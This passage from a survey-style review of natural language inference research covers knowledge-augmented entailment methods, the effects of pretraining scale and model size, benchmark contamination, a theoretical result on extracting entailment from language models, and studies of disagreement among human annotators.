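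A tree fitted on labelled pairs can improve accuracy without any new knowledge. For example, if a model often answers "neutral" where SNLI's same-event rule calls for "contradiction", the tree can learn which combinations of answers usually mean contradiction in SNLI and relabel them. The prompts also state which label each group usually goes with, such as entailment for the first, so they add hints about the task as well as facts. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez argue that the tree could find no pattern unless the groups supplied useful information, but a pattern could also come from the model's biases. Fitting a tree on answers to the same four prompts with the relations shuffled would distinguish between the two explanations.

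Their comparison on the GLUE diagnostic set, here with two labels and 1,104 pairs, isolates the relations better.

| Version | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No relations | 59.98% | 76.81% |
| ConceptNet relations as they stand | 59.78% | 77.26% |
| All groups in one prompt | 61.50% | 77.35% |
| Separate groups and decision tree | 63.49% | 77.89% |

With ungrouped relations, Llama 3.2 got two fewer pairs right and Phi-3 Medium got five more. With the complete method, Llama 3.2 got 39 more right and Phi-3 Medium got 12 more. Llama 3.2 had initially done hardly better than the 58.33% it would have scored by always answering "not entailment". Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez conclude that language models need structured knowledge and "not merely more data", but they didn't test giving a model more data. Grouping may make ConceptNet more useful to a small model, but the experiments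 don't show that the same effort spent on labelled examples would have achieved less.

### Facts written for each pair

A fixed database may not contain the fact needed to judge a sentence pair, and searching for it requires knowing what to look for. One earlier system retrieved facts from ConceptNet and Google search summaries, but it relied on keywords that people had marked by hand in each pair. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) had a language model write the fact instead. For the premise that a woman has a very big grin and the hypothesis that she has been shot, a useful fact would be that people who have been shot usually show injury or distress.

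They tested two large open models, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, on 2,000 pairs each from SNLI and Adversarial NLI. Each model wrote a fact for each pair, then judged the pair in a separate session. In the table, "direct" means the model judged without a fact, "always" means it was given one for every pair, and "selected" means it was given one only where another model had rated the fact helpful.

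| SNLI pairs | Llama, direct | Llama, always | Llama, selected | gpt-oss, direct | gpt-oss, always | gpt-oss, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 96.0% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 86.3% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Contradiction | 53.4% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| Neutral | 57.1% | 31.5% | 57.0% | 95.8% | 73.9% | 94.8% |
| All | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |

With a fact for every pair, both models recognised more contradictions and fewer neutral pairs. Any fact that connects two sentences makes them look more closely related, which is a disadvantage if the right answer is that neither settles the other. For Llama the loss on neutral pairs outweighed the gains. (The direct prompt also asked for a short explanation and worded the labels differently, so the fact may not account for the whole change.)

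Selection appears to keep the gains and avoid the losses, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated the facts, was given the correct label for each pair. The system used the answer with the fact when the rating was high and the direct answer otherwise, so the correct label influenced which answer it chose. This could raise accuracy even if the facts were worthless. If two sets of answers were each 70% correct, and each had the only correct answer for 10% of all pairs, a judge who knew the labels could reach 80% by picking between them.

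Jayaweera and colleagues describe the rating as a stand-in for an oracle that knows when a pair needs extra knowledge. On that reading, the increases of 3.9 and 8.5 points estimate how much a system might gain from such an oracle. They do not measure what a system could gain if it had to judge from the two sentences alone whether a fact would help.

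## Experiments that enlarge the pretraining text and the model

Outside databases and pretraining can both supply knowledge that labelled pairs lack. A pretraining text of billions of ordinary words mentions Mexico and Peru in far more sentences than SNLI does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the two sources in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*. They trained ten models on SNLI and ran them on the one-word replacement test of Glockner and colleagues.

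BERT and GPT (the first model of that name, from 2018) are transformers with pretraining throughout the network. ESIM with ELMo only receives word vectors from a pretrained language model, and KIM is ESIM with WordNet relations. The best model with neither language-model pretraining nor WordNet was a sentence encoder with densely connected layers and a mechanism called dynamic self-attention. Li and colleagues published each model's recall for each label. The test has 982 entailments, 47 neutral pairs and 7,164 contradictions, so overall accuracy follows from the three recalls:

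$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{982\,R_E+47\,R_N+7164\,R_C}{8193}.$$

| Model | Entailments | Neutral | Contradictions | Overall accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 26.0% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 12.8% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Dense encoder | 90.8% | 2.1% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| GPT | 84.9% | 51.1% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 98.2% | 8.5% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| ESIM | 99.4% | 6.4% | 46.6% | 52.7% |

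Only BERT beats the 87.4% that a model would score by always answering "contradiction". ESIM's 52.7% is 13 points below the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues measured for the same model on the same test. Variation between training runs probably explains much of that gap, as it did for BERT's widely varying scores on HANS. A lead of a few points on this test therefore means little, but BERT's 40-point lead over ESIM is too large for such variation to explain.

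Architecture alone had a large effect on the dense encoder's recall on contradictions. Replacing its dynamic attention with a more common kind lowered recall from 73.2% to 65.5% in tests by Li and colleagues, and replacing its dense layers with an LSTM lowered it to 47.2%, about the level of ESIM. ELMo's pretrained vectors, by contrast, added two points to ESIM and nothing to another sentence encoder. Pretraining made a large difference only in the models that were pretrained as a whole, and those also had a different architecture.

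GPT's mistakes differ from ESIM's. The published precision figures imply that ESIM answered "entailment" for about 4,300 of the 8,193 pairs and GPT for about 1,130. But GPT answered "neutral" for roughly 1,850 pairs, of which only 24 were neutral. For these pairs, the changed word evidently affected GPT's answer, but GPT did not treat the two words as mutually exclusive.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models detect the direction of an entailment. Of the 982 entailments, 950 are close paraphrases that hold in both directions, and only 32 hold in one. When the two sentences in those 32 pairs are swapped, a good model should stop predicting "entailment", so its accuracy against the original label should fall. It fell by 97 points for BERT, 84 for GPT, 78 for KIM and 25 for ESIM. The top three differ by only a handful of pairs, but ESIM still predicted entailment for most of the reversed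 pairs.

### What pretraining and WordNet each add

To see whether the two sources of knowledge overlap, Li and colleagues ran BERT and KIM on the antonym pairs from the stress tests. BERT got 56.1% of the pairs right, KIM got 49.1%, and at least one of the two got 65.2%. So KIM was right on about a fifth of the pairs that BERT got wrong (9.1 of 43.9 points), and BERT was right on about a third of those that KIM got wrong (16.1 of 50.9). On genres outside the training data, the shares were 19% and 27%.

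They conclude that pretraining and hand-built resources complement each other. But ESIM, which has no WordNet and solved only 32% of the pairs, also corrected an eighth of BERT's errors, so much of KIM's contribution may come simply from being a different model than BERT. The combined score is also an upper bound, because it counts a pair as solved if either model gets it right.

BERT missed a change from two people *inside* a café to two people *outside* it, although WordNet lists those words as opposites. KIM missed the difference between *sun-lit* and *moon-lit*, a pair that WordNet does not contain, and between a boy stepping onto *Mars* and onto *Earth*. It also missed the difference between *South Korean* and *North Korean*, although WordNet relates north to south, because its attention gave those words too little weight. The test's own labels are inconsistent. Replacing a market woman's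 tomatoes with carrots is labelled neutral, but replacing them with pumpkins is labelled a contradiction.

Cases, Luong and Potts (2017), in *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, had earlier isolated one part of pretraining, the word vectors. They changed only the vectors that an LSTM with attention started from. The model reached 76.1% on SNLI's development pairs with random vectors and 82.1% with pretrained ones, a gain of six points in a corpus with more than half a million labelled pairs. They also ran over 2,000 short trials to find good settings for each kind of vector, so bad settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

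Vectors adjusted to fit WordNet scored 80.9% on SNLI, lower than the unadjusted ones, but did better on a set of bare word pairs (95.7% against 94.5%). Cases and colleagues suggest that a vector which strongly encodes that dogs are animals makes it harder to learn that *not a dog* does not entail *not an animal*. When they added negations to the word pairs, the adjusted vectors indeed did worse as the negations grew more complex.

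### How much text different abilities need

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Some of their tests used probes to predict grammatical relations, or who did what to whom, from the model's internal vectors. Another checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ by one edit. They also fine-tuned each model on five language-understanding tasks, one of them built from the early entailment challenges.

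| Ability | How it grew with pretraining text |
|---|---|
| Grammar, by probes | 90% of the improvement came with about 10 million words |
| Sentence meaning, by probes | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | Within 9 points of people at 100 million, only 6 points better at 30 billion |
| Resolving pronouns that need common sense, by probe | Rose mainly between 1 and 30 billion |
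| Five understanding tasks, including entailment | Most rose fastest above 1 billion, and at most one had levelled off at 30 billion |

This order fits the 2015 remark that world-knowledge errors "run deeper". Models need only a modest amount of text to learn the grammar that distinguishes a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog, but they need billions of words to learn common sense. Zhang and colleagues expected models to keep improving on the understanding tasks with 10 to 100 times more text.

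Several things weaken that reading. The evidence on common sense comes from a single, noisy pronoun task. The understanding tasks require many abilities at once, and a model may encode a grammatical relation long before it uses it, as BERT did on HANS. Zhang and colleagues also mention a contrary result from experiments with T5, a transformer. With the same total amount of training, versions trained repeatedly on about 500 million words did about as well as one trained on 34 billion words without repetition. Some of the apparent need for more text may therefore be a need for longer training.

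The test set does not cover whether placing an order amounts to buying something, so the study provides little evidence about phrase meaning beyond grammar. One of the grammatical distinctions it tests depends on meaning, though. *Nobody ate more than two cookies* is acceptable English but *Nobody ate at least two cookies* is not, and even the model trained on 30 billion words never learned such contrasts reliably. The closest evidence on phrases still comes from Srikanth and colleagues, whose measure of wording effects levelled off at about 100 million tokens.

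### Base models from 7 to 405 billion parameters

Developers of large language models had nearly stopped publishing entailment scores by 2024. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reported scores for six base models, meaning models without later training to follow instructions. Three were versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from the company Mistral, the smallest with 7 billion. The tests were the development pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI, all of HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. Each question was multiple choice, and the letter the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

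Without solved examples in the prompt, all the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example raised scores greatly, three or four brought most of the gain, and scores stopped improving at about ten. A single example can hardly teach a model to make inferences, so much of the early failure must have come from the format of the question. The format may also partly explain GPT-3's poor results on Adversarial NLI, which had persuaded many that such models were bad at inference.

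Given examples, the larger models did better on nearly every test, and the best reached 80% to 90% on some. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, none passed 70%, though the larger ones scored far above a fine-tuned BERT. On αNLI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama already scored about 85%, and the larger Llama did no better. The three Llama models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the differences among them come from size, not more text.

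To study the effect of size, Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens. The larger one began to improve on Adversarial NLI and αNLI after 250 billion tokens and passed fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. The finished Llama 3.1 8B, which trained for much longer, did, so a small model seems able to exceed chance with more training.

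Accuracy may understate the small model's progress. Madaan and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how steadily each score rose, with 1 for a curve that never falls and about 0 for one without a trend. On SNLI, the small model's correlation was 0.05 for accuracy but 0.38 for the probability given to the correct answer. The large model's were 0.64 and 0.65. The small model was apparently learning something about the task before its top choice began to change.

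These amounts are far larger than the billions of words with which Zhang and colleagues saw gains. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples, whereas a base model has to infer the task from four examples in its prompt.

### Contamination and the forty errors

Since SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, a model may have seen the test pairs in pretraining. For each test item, Madaan and colleagues computed the share of its tokens that lie in a run of eight that also occurs in the pretraining text. They called an item contaminated if the share passed some threshold, and estimated the benefit as

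$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy on all items}-\text{accuracy on clean items}.$$

The gain was close to zero at nearly every threshold. HANS, which uses template sentences, overlapped very little with the pretraining text. SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI overlapped a lot, probably because their premises come from public sources. Almost every item in Adversarial NLI overlapped somewhere, so very few clean items remained at the strictest threshold, and the large gain measured there is probably noise.

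The contamination check covers only the two models trained for the study, not the Llama and Mistral models with the published scores. The smaller of the two was also at chance on three of the tests, so it had no above-chance score there that contamination could explain. The evidence against contamination therefore comes mostly from one model.

Madaan and colleagues then read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found every one open to interpretation to some degree. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba but the Cubans wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. MultiNLI's label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people in a later study of human disagreement. In another, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker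 expected to like Liddy's best. MultiNLI's label is neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people.

If the 40 were a random sample, clear-cut mistakes would probably make up less than about 7% of the model's errors on MultiNLI, since a higher rate would be unlikely to produce none in 40. That would be a large change from BERT, whose persistent errors included taking a forearm to be no longer than a couple of inches. However, "some degree" of interpretation is a weak test, and a reader who knows the model's answer can often find a reading that supports it. The examples that Madaan and colleagues print also come from ChaosNLI, the collection that supplied the hundred human answers. Its pairs are harder than average, so if all 40 came from there, one would expect them to be ambiguous.

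The next table gives accuracy on those harder pairs, about 1,500 from each source, measured against the official label and against the answer that most of the hundred people gave.

| Model | αNLI, official | αNLI, majority | MultiNLI, official | MultiNLI, majority | SNLI, official | SNLI, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 78.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 87.2% | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
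| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.5% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.4% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.4% | 81.6% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 84.1% | 83.7% | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

Replacing the official label with the majority answer changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels, and the six models gained about four points on average. On SNLI, where it changed 25%, they gained less than one point. Doubtful labels therefore make the larger models' progress on MultiNLI look somewhat smaller than it is, but even the largest model disagrees with the majority on about three pairs in ten. Larger models' probabilities for the three labels were also closer to the spread of human answers, though still much further from it than a second group of people's answers would be.

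### Scores for newer models

Few entailment scores exist for models from 2025 and 2026. Dikaios and colleagues also call reports for current models scarce, and their own tests cover small open models, mostly from 2024. On MultiNLI, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters reached 80.9%, Llama 3.1 8B 68.9% and Llama 3.2 3B 50.4%. Phi-4-mini nearly matched Gemma with only 3.8 billion parameters, reaching 80.7%, but it needed more examples to do so, and with five or fewer it often gave the same answer to every pair. All of these models scored below the 92.2% of a fine-tuned T5 from 2019.

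Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report the broadest set of newer results. They asked eight language models for one-word answers, giving them no solved examples, and fine-tuned RoBERTa models for comparison.

| Model | MultiNLI | Early entailment challenges (RTE) | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
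| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |

The two OLMo models were pretrained on the same text, so comparing them is another clean test of the effect of size. The larger model scored ten points higher on Adversarial NLI but almost no higher on MultiNLI, where the smaller one already matched fine-tuned RoBERTa.

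The models' ranking on MultiNLI is also strange. Grok 4.7 has the best score on Adversarial NLI and one of the worst on MultiNLI. Its scores come from only 400 items per task, which may explain part of the gap, but sample size can't account for a 17-point deficit. Without examples of MultiNLI's conventions, such as whether to assume that the two sentences describe the same event, a capable model may label pairs differently from the crowd workers. Muse Glimmer's low score comes largely from a bias toward one of the labels.

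*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports high accuracy on SNLI for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also gave SNLI pairs to four open reasoning models, but it did so to compare the spread of their answers with the spread of a hundred people's answers. Scores on HANS and the one-word replacement test are hard to find for models from 2025 or 2026, and may not have been published. These two tests best isolate errors about who did what to whom and about which words exclude each other, so it is unknown how often the newest models still make either error.

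### What text alone can teach about entailment

Pretraining teaches a model to predict words in text that doesn't mark which sentences follow from which. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such training cannot teach meaning, because it shows a model only the form of language and not its relation to the world. In response, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove the claim in their title, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They assume that people write with a purpose. Someone who has written *I have two cats* is unlikely to continue with *I don't have a cat*, which would be false, or with *I have a cat*, which adds nothing. How often one sentence follows another therefore gives some evidence of which sentences entail which.

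In the proof, each writer has a set of beliefs, or world, $w$, and a sentence is true in some worlds and false in others. Sentence $x$ entails $y$ if $y$ is true in every world where $x$ is, which is the same condition as the one for sets of photos in SNLI. The simplest kind of writer picks each sentence at random from those true in $w$, with stopping as one more option. Let $n(w)$ be the number of options, and let $x(w)$ be 1 if $x$ is true in $w$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over writers, the probability of a text that starts with $x$ and then $y$, and of one that starts with $x$ twice, is

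$$p(xy)=\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\frac{x(w)\,y(w)}{n(w)^2}\right],\qquad p(xx)=\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\frac{x(w)}{n(w)^2}\right].$$

The two averages differ only because of worlds where $x$ is true and $y$ is false, which add to $p(xx)$ but not to $p(xy)$. The probabilities are equal exactly when there are no such worlds, meaning that $x$ entails $y$.

A small case makes this concrete. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, each with probability one third, and the only sentences are *John has no cat*, *John has a cat* and *John has two cats*. Counting the choice to stop, a writer has two options in each of the first two worlds and three in the last. With $x$ for *two cats* and $y$ for *a cat*,

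$$p(xy)=p(xx)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{27},\qquad p(yx)=\tfrac1{27},\qquad p(yy)=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac{13}{108}.$$

The first equality shows that two cats entail a cat. Since $p(yx)$ is about 0.04 and $p(yy)$ about 0.12, the reverse does not hold.

Real writers don't choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues prove a second theorem for writers who follow the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which tell speakers to be informative and brief. Such a writer produces a text $z$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha I(z;w)-c(z))$, where $I$ is the information the text gives a reader about $w$, $c$ is its cost, for example its length, and $\alpha$ sets how much information counts. For these writers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

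$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\mathrm{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\mathrm{end})},$$

where *end* means that the writer stops. After *I have two cats*, the sentence *I have a cat* is as pointless as it would be after *I have a cat* itself. Dividing by the probability of stopping cancels what has nothing to do with information.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, which is hard to achieve in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that determining entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. A language model can generalise to sentences it has never met, but the formula depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that training does little to make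 a model estimate its probability well. When they simulated ideal writers with seven possible utterances, a simple language model could distinguish entailments from non-entailments. They expected the neural models of the day to fail at this on natural language.

### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They turned the theorem into a score,

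$$E(x,y)=\log p(xy)-\log p(x\,\mathrm{end})-\log p(yy)+\log p(y\,\mathrm{end}),$$

which the theory expects to be near 0 for entailments and higher otherwise. On the early entailment challenges, MultiNLI, WANLI and Adversarial NLI, the score did distinguish entailments from other pairs well above chance, and models that predicted text better also did better on this test. But it worked the wrong way round, with higher scores for the entailments. Leaving out the contradictions, which nobody would expect to follow their premises, gave much the same result.

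People evidently write sentences that follow from what they have just written. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews and looked for cases where the first five entail the sixth. After they checked the cases by hand, these made up 0.24% of the Wikipedia sample and 1.9% of one news sample. A strictly Gricean writer would produce them perhaps once in 100,000 sentences. Some repeated a point for emphasis, and others drew a conclusion or summed up, as when a reviewer describes watery oysters at length and then calls them disappointing.

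They tentatively suggest that writers prefer to lead up to a conclusion because the earlier sentences make it easier to take in. This could reverse the score, but it does not yet explain why pairs that depend on *and* and *or* followed the original theory. Word overlap may also explain part of the result, since entailed hypotheses in crowd-written corpora often reuse words from their premises, and language models give high probability to words that have just occurred. Pairs that differ only in *all* and *some* are less affected by word overlap, and the reversed score worked on pairs of that kind too.

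The theorem has since needed a correction, because a score of zero can also come from a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it. The test may therefore accept some rare pairs that it should reject. The theorem still gives reason to think that text holds usable evidence about entailment, including entailment between phrases. For example, if *placing an order* entails buying something, that affects how often people go on to mention the purchase. The proof does not show that any particular model recovers this evidence.

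### Lappin's assessment and the age of its evidence

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the computational linguist Shalom Lappin (2026) grants that models often match or surpass people on purely linguistic tasks, such as making verbs agree with distant subjects. But he judges them "still at a significant distance from human performance" on inference that requires knowledge of word meanings and the world.

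His evidence on entailment is old for a paper of June 2026. He cites Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2019 workshop report that BERT loses accuracy on unfamiliar data sets, and a 2021 finding that it scores surprisingly high on sentences with whole classes of words removed. The most recent study he cites, by Sadat and Caragea in 2024, used sentence pairs from computer science papers. On these, experts reached an $F_1$ of 89.3, people without expertise 79.8, fine-tuned RoBERTa 77.2, and Llama 2, given three examples, 51.8.

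Even these results are less damning than his summary suggests. RoBERTa came within three points of the non-experts, and its score fell only about two points on an unfamiliar branch of computer science. The weak score belongs to Llama 2, a model from 2023. He includes newer models in his sections on reading medical images and on planning, but not in the one on inference.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have now repeated the word-removal experiment on their eight newer models. They measure the share of above-chance performance that survives,

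$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. With all the nouns gone, fine-tuned RoBERTa keeps $R=72$ on MultiNLI. Its accuracy is therefore still about 73%, on items that people often find impossible to label. The newer models that answer directly keep between 36 and 70. On Adversarial NLI, the same models keep only 14 to 29.

Memorized test pairs do not seem to explain the scores. OLMo's pretraining data is public, and a search of an earlier version found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. If memorization protected the scores, they should have fallen less on Adversarial NLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its telltale words. All eight models handled missing nouns better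 on the MultiNLI-style items, but that advantage reversed when function words and words like *not* were removed instead.

High scores on corrupted sentences therefore reflect how crowd workers wrote MultiNLI more than what a model can do. BERT's scores are weak evidence for Lappin's conclusion that it lacks "deeper lexical semantic reasoning", because a capable model would exploit the same clues. The experiment doesn't prove that BERT can reason this way either. Models can also use knowledge in place of such reasoning. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the models kept much of their performance because they could answer many questions without the passage, which is another form of attestation bias.

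Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, did not follow the pattern. Without nouns it kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, so its scores depend less on which benchmark the clues come from. Tests of BERT and Llama 2 could not have provided this evidence, but it is weak evidence at most, because the study included only one such model and 400 items per task.

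## Studies of disagreement among human judges

A model is marked wrong when its answer differs from the official label, which is usually the majority vote of a few people. In SNLI, the five judges of each pair were unanimous on only 58% of the pairs they checked. Madaan and colleagues read 40 Llama errors and found all of them open to interpretation. Some recorded errors may therefore be reasonable answers. Pairs that require world knowledge are the hardest to settle, because their label depends on how sure a judge must be before saying that one sentence follows from another.

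### Certain or very probable

Researchers have defined entailment in two ways. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes a 2006 definition under which a text entails a hypothesis if readers would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", given common background knowledge. SNLI's checkers instead had to decide whether a caption was definitely correct. *Entailed Between the Lines* still uses "definitely correct", while the prompt for an automatic judge in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses "most likely true".

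The correct label for the 2015 burning-car pair depends on what "follows" means. The premise is that a race car driver leaps from a burning car, and the hypothesis is that a race car driver is escaping danger. If "follows" means "certainly follows", the pair is neutral, because the driver could be a stunt performer with a fire crew standing by, or could jump into the path of another car. If it means "very probably follows", the pair is an entailment, since nearly everyone who leaps from a burning car wants to get away from the fire. SNLI labels the pair entailment, so the feature classifier and the LSTM, which answered neutral, were wrong by the official label but right under the stricter reading.

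Judges can even disagree about the label while agreeing completely about the driver. Suppose that all of them think the hypothesis is 97% likely, that 60% of them answer "entailment" at anything above 90%, and that the other 40% insist on certainty. (The numbers are invented.) The votes then split 60 to 40. If five judges vote, the chance that at least three of them answer "entailment" is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68,$$

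so about a third of the time the official label would be neutral.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a real pair that may work this way. Someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", Sir James nods, and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 judges, 63 answered entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Other split votes come from sentences with two interpretations. One hypothesis could be about the time before or after a product's release, and it clearly follows only if it is about the time after. A 60–40 vote on such a pair shows how many people chose each interpretation, and it may be that none of them thinks the hypothesis is 60% likely.

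The two readings also make a result in *Entailed Between the Lines* harder to interpret. A model trained on SNLI recognised 94.3% of entailments that follow from the wording, but only 50.0% of those that a reader has to infer. In one pair that requires inference, Sophie answers an invitation to a party with "I am too tired", and the hypothesis is that she would prefer not to attend. A model that had learned to accept only certain conclusions as entailments would reject many such pairs, and so would a strict human judge.

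### Fifty judges per pair

To find out whether disagreement is just noise, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five data sets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people. The judges answered on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After the researchers removed unreliable judges and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

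If everyone makes the same inference and the differences are noise, the answers should form a single bell curve around the true answer. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture of several,

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1,$$

where the fitting procedure chose the number of curves $K$. They then compared how probable each model made the ten answers it had not seen. Extra curves can always be made to fit the answers already seen, but curves that reflect only chance should not help to predict what other people answer.

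A single bell curve was enough to describe the answers for most pairs. Where the procedure chose more than one, the mixture usually predicted unseen answers at least as well as a single curve did. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the answers. Pairs with three substantial curves were rare. In one pair, judges disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The 20% may overstate how many pairs have two stable answers, because judges answered on a slider. Answers that pile up at one end of the slider and trail off toward the middle don't form a bell curve, so two curves may fit them better even if every judge made the same inference.

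Judges disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, they saw 300 pairs of related words on their own, in a sentence, or with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture over the single curve also rose, from 0.11 to about 0.2. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for bare words, but draw on world knowledge and guess at the writer's intentions when they read a paragraph. Paragraphs are also more tiring to judge, but tired judges would be more likely to scatter their answers than to cluster around two values.

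### A hundred judges per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs from the development sets on which only three of the five original judges had agreed. Workers had to pass a test first, and the researchers blocked those who later got too many easy check pairs wrong. The instructions defined entailment as "definitely correct".

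The majority of the 100 new judges overturned 25% of these SNLI labels and 32% of the MultiNLI ones, or about 4% and 5% of the labels in the full development sets. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the new judges answered neutral. As in the burning car example, the hypothesis is a good guess about an ordinary situation. An entailment model that answered "neutral" would have been marked wrong, even though nearly all the new judges gave the same answer.

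Nie and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much the judges disagreed, measured by the entropy of their answers,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of judges who chose label $c$. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the three labels get equal shares. The accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models fell from about 90% on the pairs with the least disagreement to about 50% on those with the most. Madaan and colleagues found the same decline for Llama 3.1 405B.

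Part of this decline would occur even if a model answered exactly as an ordinary person does. If a share $m$ of the judges chose the majority label, a randomly chosen judge matches it with probability $m$, which is close to 1 where people agree and about a half where they are evenly split between two labels. But disputed pairs may also be harder in other ways, so the decline doesn't show that every error on them is harmless.

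### Mistakes and legitimate variation

Some disagreement comes from judges who misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such mistakes from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

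A label counts as a mistake if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and both stood by this. One answered entailment but later rejected the explanation, as did everyone else. Another answered contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars, and later rejected that explanation, though two of the others found it reasonable. Entailment and contradiction therefore count as mistakes, and neutral does not.

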